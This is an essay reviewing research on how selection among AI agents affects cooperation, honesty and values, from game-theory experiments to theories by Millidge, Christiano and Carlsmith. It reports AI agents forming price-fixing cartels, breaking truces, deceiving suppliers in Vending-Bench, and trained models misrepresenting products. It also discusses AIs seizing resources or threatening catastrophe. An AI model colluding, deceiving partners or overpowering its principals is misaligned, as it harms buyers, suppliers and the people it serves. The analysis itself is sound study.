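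Generosity rose sharply in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only a little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. How the models tend to write strategies may therefore explain some of the change, and Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral version of the experiment to rule this out.

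In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and revised their own instructions after seeing how they had done, without copying one another. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 6 to 48 percent, while a measure of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Some of the extra wins may have come from honest ways of being more persuasive.

### Selecting models and attitudes

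Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose an AI assistant. A user picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written strategies for both attitudes in advance, and the assistants used these to play three 20-round games:

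- In the public goods game, players could pay into a pot that doubled and was then split equally.
- In the collective risk game, the group avoided a disaster if at least half its members paid to prevent it.
- In the common pool game, players harvested a resource that grew back unless they took too much.

Players saw how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones. After each set of games, every user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 percent if both had done equally well and 73 percent if the other had done better by the largest possible margin. There were also occasional random changes. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0 percent at the worst possible total for the group and 100 percent at the best.

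| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions won in all three games when groups were large. One reason, in the public goods game, is that a player who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from each other. If half of all users are group-minded, one in every 16 four-player groups consists entirely of such users and does very well, as Turchin's cooperative societies did in war. For a group of 64, the chance of this is less than one in a billion billion.

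These assistants had no reputations, couldn't choose their partners and couldn't make agreements. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with such tools. They told six agents to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In some games, agents played the same partner repeatedly. In others, they could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or sign contracts that attached payments to actions. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves.

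Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. The switching follows the same kind of rule that spreads defectors in the helping game. Scores run from 0, when everyone defects, to 100, when everyone cooperates.

| Rules of the game | Score with all six equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 7 | 2 |
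| Repeated with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Selection wiped out the little cooperation there was in single rounds, but the same kind of selection made cooperation almost universal under the other rules. GPT-4o did badly either way. In single rounds, it lost points by cooperating about half the time in most of the games. Under the other rules, it sometimes recognized the best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

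The agents mostly justified cooperating by saying it benefited them. Self-interest is enough for good conduct to spread, but these results provide no evidence that good motives spread too.

### Survival pressure and mate choice

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, compared two kinds of competition among 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade or attack each other, and an agent that ran out of food died. One run had 76 attacks in 60 turns, and 3 agents survived. A repeat had 85 attacks and 4 survivors.

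In the mate-choice version, eight agents could propose having offspring and the other eight could accept or refuse. No agent attacked another in 40 turns, and 12 of the 19 agents that ever lived were alive at the end. Agents needed the same amount of food per turn in both versions, so easier survival doesn't explain the difference. An agent that needs another's consent to reproduce has an obvious reason not to attack it.

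But Pasichnyk ran the mate-choice version only once, on a smaller grid, and gave those agents extra options such as sending messages. The agents traded no more often than before, making 6 trades in 40 turns compared with 11 in 60. Offspring inherited traits like strength and speed, but the same model controlled every agent, so the experiment shows how one model reacted to a new situation and involved no selection of values.

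Pasichnyk also varied the food cost in the survival version. Trades peaked at 29 when the cost was moderate and fell to 8 when it was so high that agents soon died. Each level had only about one run, so this is weak evidence that moderate competition encourages trade and severe competition ends it.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Selection on weights changes the model itself, so the result can carry over to every copy and every prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news event, the model wrote two versions. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict what the simulated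 audience thought of each version.

The trained models usually won more often, and harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. With the second method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. Disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent in its campaign statements and from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in its social media posts. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In the one exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent while the posts became more popular.

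Most of the models' output was still free of these problems after training. The cause is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen pitches might also have made the models less accurate. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, yet they misrepresented products more often. The gains in appeal did extend beyond simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

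### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Companies also select models for ability, and two 2025 studies suggested that this might make models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, while its reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16. Google's ordinary model cooperated in 96 and its reasoning model in 3. But reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated in 100 trials without it and 96 with it.

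Groups of four agents also played a public goods game for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. But all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. Users would therefore switch to o1 if they compared their agent with others in the same group, but choose GPT-4o if they compared whole groups.

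In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents reward or punish each other over 15 rounds and gave them no explicit goal. Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens (here units of money), about the same as people in a similar experiment. Agents running on the reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4. Other models fell in between, and the reasoning model with the highest contributions came close to the ordinary model with the lowest. The ordinary models mostly used rewards, whereas people relied more on punishment.

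Newer models have largely closed this gap by cooperating less. Tewolde and colleagues found that the recent models they tested almost always defected in single rounds, with or without reasoning. They suggest this may be because developers now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. The instructions asked the models to earn points, though, so defecting was the correct answer in a single round. The models could also work out when cooperation would earn more, and they cooperated in most repeated games.

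### When the agents that cooperate are sellers

Cooperation between sellers can hurt buyers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes pricing agents that settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written reasoning, and small changes to their prompts changed prices substantially. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had another model repeatedly improve the advice shared by two competing sellers. The sellers learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, including in markets that weren't used to develop the advice.

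Such collusion may be easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were about 29 percent below the study's benchmark when agents were explicitly told not to collude, even if the agents were patient. Differences in model size didn't help buyers much, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but often made less profit when they did.

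The most realistic tests come from Andon Labs, a startup that has AI agents run simulated businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a separate test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Vending-Bench arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the successor model, Opus 4.8, formed fewer cartels and earned less. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

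The agents often broke these deals too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the same test, while GPT broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one round, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, so the agent that broke the most truces came second.

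Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no price collusion among three newer models, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four arena games. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone, so deceiving suppliers doesn't guarantee success. Nobody copied or removed agents in these tests, but a buyer who chose a model from the leaderboard would see its balance and not whether it had deceived suppliers.

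### Inherited or selected?

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of advice to share, keep promises and return favors. Developers then train them further to be helpful. GPT-4o's cooperation in a single round can't have come from competition between agents, because there had been none. The models' training data also includes writing about the prisoner's dilemma itself. Li and Shirado didn't tell their agents how many rounds they would play, partly because the models might have learned from research papers that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games.

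Differences between companies' models also suggest inheritance. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected almost 32,000 decisions in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Google's models in those tournaments as aggressive and OpenAI's as cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar found a similar pattern himself, though Google's two models differed considerably from each other.

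To separate selection from inheritance, researchers need to know what would have happened if success had made no difference. Zúñiga Bolívar's design makes this easy to calculate. Four models, each with three styles of prompt, wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Copies of successful players then replaced others in a population of 12 until all had the same attitude. If success made no difference, a population with eight aggressive players would end up entirely aggressive in 67 percent of runs.

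Aggression won in only 12 to 65 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, so selection favored the less aggressive strategies even when they began as a minority. Inheritance from people still played a part, because the models had learned from them how to write a good cooperative strategy. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being accidentally flipped, aggression won in 52 to 77 percent of runs, and the less aggressive strategies lost most of their advantage. In theory, such mistakes also hurt tit-for-tat.

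The selfish takeover that Willis and colleagues found conflicts less with these results than it seems to. A player with one partner can punish that partner for defecting, whereas a player in an anonymous group of 64 can only stop contributing, which hurts everyone.

The generosity AI agents inherit from humans could still determine whether a population ends up cooperating. In the three runs where Vallinder and Hughes' Claude agents built lasting cooperation, first-generation donors gave away an average of at least 50 percent of what they had. In the two runs that didn't, they gave 44 and 47 percent. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but inherited habits may give cooperation a start that selection can then strengthen.

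### Honesty, strangers and those who cannot repay

Honest dealing did best when agents could respond to a partner's conduct or bind each other to an agreement. It did worst when the other party couldn't check what the agents said, as with the simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment and the suppliers in Andon Labs' tests. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 moved toward schemes similar to price-fixing even after recognizing that price-fixing might violate American competition law.

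Equal concern for strangers has less support. Tewolde and colleagues also had agents change partners every round and showed them each new partner's record. Agents scored only 32 out of 100 with a simple record and 23 with a fuller one, although good records can sustain cooperation in theory. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Better records may help less than the theory implies if agents don't know how to use them.

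Some models act on behalf of strangers. In one of Li and Shirado's games, an agent could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so every time, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and o1 did so in 59. The agent gained nothing from punishing, so this looks like the habit of fairness that people showed in the bargaining experiments.

The dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, provides the most direct evidence of concern for those who cannot repay. GPT-4o gave away half on average, and o1 gave 42 percent. Google's and DeepSeek's reasoning models gave 30 and 28 percent, well below the ordinary versions, but a purely self-interested player would give nothing. None of these experiments subjected such giving to selection. If agents multiplied in proportion to what they kept, one that kept everything would outgrow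 one that gave away 28 percent by nearly 40 percent in each round. In Andon Labs' arena, which came closer to a real business, Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six games, according to TechRepublic.

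## Would cooperation that survives only because it pays still be a good value?

The agents in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment mostly justified cooperating by saying that it benefited them. AI agents might deal honestly with each other on that basis for a very long time without caring about honesty. The AI researcher Beren Millidge finds this less alarming than many people do. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he argued that human values also began as ways to compete, and that competition among AIs could produce recognizable versions of those values.

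### Values as stored shortcuts

Millidge was answering a fear he associates with Scott Alexander, that competition among huge numbers of AIs would eliminate every value that doesn't help them multiply. He starts with plankton, which exist in a great many kinds even though they compete intensely for the same sunlight in much the same water. No single kind has replaced the others because energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, and when a species becomes very common, its rivals gain by evolving ways to counter it. This is a good reason to doubt that competition makes all agents alike but a much weaker reason to expect them to be good, and Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values at all.

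Human values came out of the same kind of competition. On Millidge's account, groups that cooperated overpowered individuals who fought each other. Affection helped animals keep allies, and anger made them punish cheats. Societies later turned such drives into ideas they could teach, like duty, charity and justice, because every child is born without knowing the rules. He thinks liberalism spread for a similar reason. It lets people who disagree work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

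Millidge thinks a value is a stored shortcut for what usually benefits the person who holds it. People could in principle have worked out each time whether cooperating would benefit them, but he thinks this would have taken too much thought. For example, stealing usually brings retaliation, and the exceptions are hard to find, so people adopted a rule against stealing.

Millidge therefore disagrees with those who think good values need slack, meaning room to depart from what competition rewards. He argues that most such departures are bad, so slack mainly produces random drift toward things people don't value. Buchanan and Powell think the widest human sympathies developed where people had this slack. Millidge's view fits the history of honest dealing better, since trade rewarded it. But concern for animals and the powerless rarely made anyone richer, so its history fits Buchanan and Powell's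 view better.

In the online discussion of the talk, one reader agreed that slack doesn't reliably produce goodness but added that competition doesn't either. Millidge mostly accepted this. He claims only that competition can produce goodness, that it did so among humans, and that the result depends on the circumstances.

### What the result depends on

Millidge lists several conditions under which cooperative values evolve, and asks whether AIs would meet them.

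| Condition | What might be different among AIs |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | One agent might become far stronger than the rest |
| Both sides can gain from dealing with each other | Agents obsessed with a single goal would have less to trade |
| Agents need ways to prevent cheating and deception | Mind-reading might make both impossible |
| Agents remember each other and meet again | AIs may have better memories and longer lives |
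| Agents can communicate well | AIs could exchange their internal states directly |
| Agents can't calculate everything | AIs might work out the best move every time |

AIs might remember and communicate better than humans. Millidge stresses that even when one agent is stronger than any other, the others can form a coalition against it until it is stronger than all of them together. He says a world where nobody could cheat would be close to a utopia, though many human values would then lose their purpose.

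The limit on how much AIs can calculate matters most for their motives. Millidge expects that AIs without this limit would build something recognizable as a civilization but have no values in the moral philosopher's sense. They would have only "the endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect", though they might never find it optimal to defect.

In an earlier online comment, Millidge argued that most AI systems wouldn't plan far ahead, because long-term planning takes more computing power and many tasks don't need it. If so, many AIs would go on using shortcuts. But the agents with the most to gain from a well-timed betrayal would have the most reason to use the extra computing power to plan ahead.

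### Habit and loyalty

Another critic objected that a stored shortcut isn't the same as caring. A commuter who catches the same train every morning without thinking about it isn't loyal to the train, because she'll stop taking it when she changes jobs.

Suppose three agents have kept a contract for years, and breaking it then becomes profitable. The agent that calculates every move breaks it at once. The one that keeps contracts out of habit breaks it as soon as it notices the change. The one that values keeping its word for its own sake doesn't break it, or holds out until someone retrains it or it stands to lose too much. The critic saw little moral difference between calculation and habit, since both end in betrayal. People often drop habits that no longer serve them, so an agent wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do the same.

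This is a strong objection to treating values as shortcuts, but it may not apply to everything Millidge describes. Parents don't stop loving a child who turns out to be expensive. That feeling evolved, and they don't lose it by working out that it doesn't benefit them. Developers likewise train values into an AI before it makes any decisions. It's an open question whether those values would be more like parental love or the commuter's habit.

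The difference between sincere and calculating agents matters even if selection eventually removes the sincere ones. Suppose cooperation stops being advantageous, and sincere agents now lose 2 percent of their growth each round by keeping their word. Calculating agents would betray their partners in the first round. If sincere agents start as nine tenths of the population, they still make up half of it after 109 rounds, or about 27 years if developers replace their models every three months.

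### Partners too weak to matter

Another reply to Millidge was that competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power. Humans are the strongest species on Earth, and the way they have treated other species gives little reason to expect good treatment from AIs, which might soon be stronger than humans.

Millidge already conceded much of this in the same discussion. He thinks many kinds of agents may come to cooperate with one another, but that they might do so without having anything like human values and without including humans. His first condition implies that humans could be left out, since a coalition doesn't need members who add nothing to its strength.

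Some people rescue injured birds and campaign against factory farms because they sincerely care about animals, even though the animals can't reward them. A purely calculating species would have no such people. But factory farming has grown enormously despite their efforts, so sincere concern in some members of a powerful group may not be enough to protect the weak.

### When it pays not to calculate

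Selection can favor sincerity if others can detect it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) shows how, using the "envelope game". Each round has four steps.

1. The first player gets a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by cheating this time. The amount is usually small but occasionally huge.
2. She opens the envelope or leaves it sealed.
3. She cooperates or cheats.
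4. Her partner, who has seen both choices, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

Suppose each player earns 1 in every round that she cooperates, and *w* is 0.9, so a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each. Cheating earns her 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 40 in the other, and her partner loses 20 whenever she cheats.

If her partner leaves only when she cheats, her best plan is to open every envelope, cooperate while the temptation is small, and cheat when it is 40. On average she gains about 26 and he loses about 6, so he would have been better off never meeting her. If he leaves as soon as she opens an envelope, cheating gets her at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 on average, less than the 10 she gets by always cooperating, so her best plan is to cooperate and never look.

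Let *a* be her gain from a round of cooperation, *p* the chance of a small temptation, and *c*<sub>l</sub> and *c*<sub>h</sub> the small and large temptations. Refusing to look makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail when

*p* × *c*<sub>l</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>h</sub> ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*) < *c*<sub>h</sub>.

The relationship must be worth more than the average temptation but less than the largest one. If the largest temptation were only 8, she would cooperate even after looking, and her partner wouldn't need to care about her motives.

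In simulations where more successful strategies spread, Hoffman and colleagues found that populations could settle on cooperating without looking, but could also settle on cheating every time. The model fits some ordinary reactions, such as thinking better of someone who returns a lost wallet immediately than of someone who hesitates first. The biologist Robert Trivers had likewise warned in 1971 that a person who makes amends out of calculation may cheat again when it is safer.

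Direct evidence that people use this signal is mixed. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided, and that those who did so were more trustworthy. But FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, published in 2024, as a failure.

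An AI agent that might one day be able to seize its owner's business faces a temptation like the one in the model, which is rare, large and ruinous for the other side. Its owner would have good reason to prefer an agent that never considers seizing the business. But the owner can act on that preference only if they can tell whether the agent is considering it and can still end the relationship.

### Can anyone see an AI calculating?

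The model assumes that nobody can look while appearing not to. This is fairly realistic for humans, because deliberation slows their answers, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate. Frank's theory that emotions reveal character relies on similar signs. An AI agent has no pupils or heart rate to observe, and it could compare its options too quickly for a partner to notice the delay.

Some agents write their calculations down. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted their agents' reasoning into categories that included maximizing payoffs and free-riding. But an agent could calculate without writing anything down, or have a copy do it elsewhere. A partner would have to inspect the agent's computation, and everything connected to it, to be sure that the agent hadn't calculated its payoffs.

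If such inspection worked, it could replace sincerity, much as readable commitments could replace a conscience. An agent would pass the inspection without caring about anybody if it were built never to calculate what it would gain by cheating a particular partner.

Outsiders would bear most of the loss. Humans can't inspect a friend's commitments one by one, so they watch how the friend treats other people. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this is why people recoil from anyone who uses others, even when the relationship currently benefits both sides. They also cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with someone who had helped a third party without expecting that anyone could return the favor. Kindness to those who cannot return it therefore has some competitive value among humans, because it is evidence of character. An agent that could prove its commitment to each partner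 separately would not need that evidence.

### When calculation becomes cheap

Sincerity also saved people the trouble of thinking. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) models this with agents that face two kinds of situation. With probability *p*, an interaction has future consequences, and an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates too. Otherwise it is a single round of something like the helping game, where an agent always does better by refusing. Instinct takes no effort but, in the simplest version, can't tell the two situations apart. Deliberation can, but it takes an amount of effort that varies randomly between zero and some maximum.

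An agent that cooperates by instinct benefits from deliberating only when it avoids the cost *c* of helping in a one-off round. It should therefore deliberate whenever deliberating costs less than *c* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of interactions that have consequences. If *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.8, the limit is 0.2. The table shows how often such an agent still helps in one-off rounds as the cost of deliberating falls.

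| Highest possible cost of deliberating | One-off rounds in which the agent helps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent |
| 0.5 | 60 percent |
| 0.25 | 20 percent |
| 0.2 or less | None |

An agent that can easily calculate its own benefit still cooperates wherever it gains from doing so. It drops only the generosity that brings no return. In people, that generosity spills over from cooperation that does benefit them, and it leads them to treat strangers fairly even when nobody can reward or punish them.

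Deliberation doesn't always work against cooperation. In an earlier version of the model, selection never favored agents that used deliberation to overcome an impulse to defect, but *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) argues that this result depends on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. So deliberation might also lead selfish agents to cooperate, but only where they could see a benefit.

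People seem to cooperate more in one-off games when they rely on intuition. Bear and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis that found this effect, but not where cooperating was in people's own interest. Li and Shirado see a parallel in the language models they tested, where the versions that reasoned at length generally gave less.

Deliberation can take little effort and still not be worth doing, because it can be wrong. An agent saves 1 point when it correctly recognizes a one-off meeting, but when it mistakes a lasting relationship for one, it loses the 2 points that mutual help would have earned. With the helping game's payoffs, if 80 percent of interactions have consequences and everyone else cooperates by instinct, deliberation must be right about 89 percent of the time to be worthwhile, even if it takes no effort. If 98 percent of interactions have consequences, it must be right about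 99 percent of the time.

Very capable agents would reason more accurately, but they could still make mistakes because they lack information, such as whether they will meet a partner again. Records that make more dealings traceable would raise *p*, which would make calculation less worthwhile even as better hardware reduced the effort it takes. Instinctive cooperation could therefore last among AIs if almost every dealing had consequences. It would be least likely to last where agents could reliably identify the few dealings that had none.

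### Does the motive matter in itself?

Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would say that a merchant who returns an overpayment does the same good whatever the motive. If Millidge's calculating AIs found that defecting was never in their interest, they would cheat nobody, and on this view their cooperation would be as good as cooperation from honest motives. Immanuel Kant held that an action's moral worth depends on the principle behind it, not on what it achieves. By that standard, a civilization of calculating agents could be peaceful and reliable even if none of its actions had moral worth.

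Hoffman and colleagues think people judge motives because motives help to predict betrayal. But the origin of a concern doesn't settle whether it is justified. Parental love also evolved because it was useful, and few people think less of it for that. So a consequentialist can't conclude from its origin alone that the concern with motives would be pointless where nobody could betray anyone.

Motive also seems to be part of some goods, such as friendship. Prvulovich (2025) argues in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* that AI systems probably can't be friends, because friendship requires mutuality and authenticity. A consequentialist who counts friendship among the good results could agree that a world of fully dependable trading partners would be missing something. That would add to the loss of play, and perhaps of consciousness, that Bostrom fears.

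Refusing to calculate isn't always better, however. A hospital with a limited budget has to choose which treatments to buy, even if a doctor who won't put a price on any life seems admirable. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people who refuse even to consider such trade-offs gain trust for themselves but leave society worse off. They also point out that people want politicians to weigh how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their own reelection. A sincere AI agent could likewise calculate a great deal about how its actions would affect others, as long as it left its own advantage out of the calculation.

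The two moral views differ most over agents that can return each other's help, because a calculating agent and a sincere one may behave identically as long as cooperation benefits them. The views differ much less over how agents should treat animals, future people and humans with nothing left to offer. A calculating agent has no reason to help these groups unless someone else rewards it, so even a person who cares only about results has a reason to want sincere agents.

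## Can agents with better values keep their share of power?

Sincere agents can protect the helpless only while they have the resources to do so. In the earlier example, they grow 2 percent less each round because they keep their word, so their share of the population keeps falling. In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents with good values could avoid this decline by competing as hard as anyone else, saving what they gain, and using it to do good later.

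### Save now, give later

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making people happy while the second only expands, the second will soon own nearly everything. But the first agent can predict this, so it will also gather resources and defend itself until it can safely spend them. As long as both follow the same strategy, selection can't favor one over the other.

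An altruist can give away much more if it saves first. Suppose its wealth starts at $1 million and would grow by 5 percent a year without giving. If it gives away 1 percent of its wealth each year, its wealth grows by only 4 percent a year. After a century it has given away $12.4 million and has $50.5 million left. If it gives nothing until the end of the century, it has $131.5 million, so it could give away $81 million and still have $50.5 million. But the people who would have received the $12.4 million get nothing, and many of them will have died before the altruist starts to give.

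Christiano offered two reasons why selection has not worked this way in the past. Animals, including humans, mostly follow drives with short-term aims and rarely plan backward from a distant goal, so the ones that happened to want food, territory and offspring multiplied. Humans also can't copy their values exactly. Children grow up with values of their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. AI agents might be able to plan far ahead and pass on their values intact, in which case neither reason would apply to them.

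Christiano thought selection would then favor patience. Patient investors end up with more money than impatient ones, and people who care about the government of the next century will use their influence to shape it instead of to win today. He also thought that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic, because their selfish wishes tend to concern their own lives, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

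### Patient agents with bad values

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides this argument into three premises and doubts all of them: that people who care about the distant future will have the most influence over it, that most of those people have good values, and that the future will go well if both of these are true.

The second premise leaves out fanatics such as the Nazis and Maoists, who also had plans for the distant future. Crawford models this with the same kind of selection rule that spreads defectors in the helping game. Far-sighted altruists start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 percent, then falls as the fanatics take over.

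Crawford doesn't expect any single fanatical group to keep such a lead permanently. In another run, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and spread at only 0.8 the rest of the time. The altruists spread at a steady 1.5 and come to outnumber the fanatics, even though one fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists. The outcome depends on rates that nobody knows how to estimate, which is Crawford's main reason for refusing to predict a good future.

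The first premise may fail because altruists hesitate, worrying about how many people a mistake could harm and knowing they may be wrong about the facts or about what is good. People who think only of the next few years have fewer such worries and can still change the distant future without meaning to. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the US from the Paris climate agreement. The third premise may also fail, because altruists with sole control of the future could still ruin it by building AI that didn't share their values, or by giving it values they would have rejected after more thought.

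Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that selfish agents can be patient too. Someone who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care what happens millions of years from now. Tomasik accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive, but expects them to remain a minority among companies, states and rich individuals that also plan carefully. He doubts that thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace a corporation that already influences the government. He thinks powerful agents would probably keep cooperating with each other, but that compassion for animals and other powerless beings might not last.

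These objections weaken Christiano's optimistic forecast more than his basic point. Good values can survive selection for patience as long as good agents can do whatever their rivals do, though this selection doesn't make good values win.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later examined that condition in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The humans could decide later how to use that influence.

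Suppose such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. If every group copies the AI's strategy, each should end up with as much influence as the AI on average, so humans should keep 99 percent.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concluded that it isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. For instance, humans also want to enjoy the present. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to the future, and an AI with 1 percent of all resources devotes everything, the AI's share of influence over the future rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. An agent with 1 percent of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy a threat to destroy what it wants to save. But Christiano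 thinks a large majority usually doesn't need to copy a minority's methods, because it can stop the minority instead.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that an AI that defers to its owner will repeat its owner's mistakes. The owner may not understand a subtle plan well enough to approve it, whereas a rival AI with no owner needs nobody's approval. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that serves what its owner would want on reflection, such as gaining influence that the owner can use later. Dai still thought Christiano needed to explain how an AI could both defer to humans and compete with AIs that don't.

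### Races that nobody wants

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often treat as one. The first is a race that everyone involved would prefer to slow down. In an arms race, for example, each country builds weapons because the other does, though both would rather spend the money elsewhere. Hanson's colonists, who burn up the resources they find as they race between the stars, may be in the same position. Everyone in such a race has a reason to agree to slow down, and agents that can inspect each other's code or merge their goals may find it easier to agree than humans do. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind.

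Coordination won't solve the other problem, in which one side has an advantage that good agents can't copy and that it doesn't want to give up. A rival with strange goals doesn't necessarily have such an advantage. An AI that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible, for example, would fight for resources just as a utilitarian would, and would be just as willing to sign a treaty that left more of them to use afterward. Carlsmith therefore looks for specific things that a good agent must do, or refuse to do, that could put it at a disadvantage.

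A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or exploit anyone, and this puts it at the greatest disadvantage where nobody can check its conduct or the victims can't retaliate. The most effective strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, and a good agent that copied it would then cause the harm it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith thinks a century or so of history is too little evidence about which political systems are the most competitive, though many people take comfort from the success of liberal democracies.

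An AI that cares about people also has the burden of protecting them. For example, it would have to take seriously a rival's threat to release an engineered plague. Christiano thinks such an AI could, in the extreme, put humans into storage and revive them later, though most people would hate a world where this was necessary. The rival would have weak points too, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. But if an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival could also redirect it by changing its owner's mind.

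Good agents may also need to use resources to keep their successors' values from drifting. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value doesn't need to do this.

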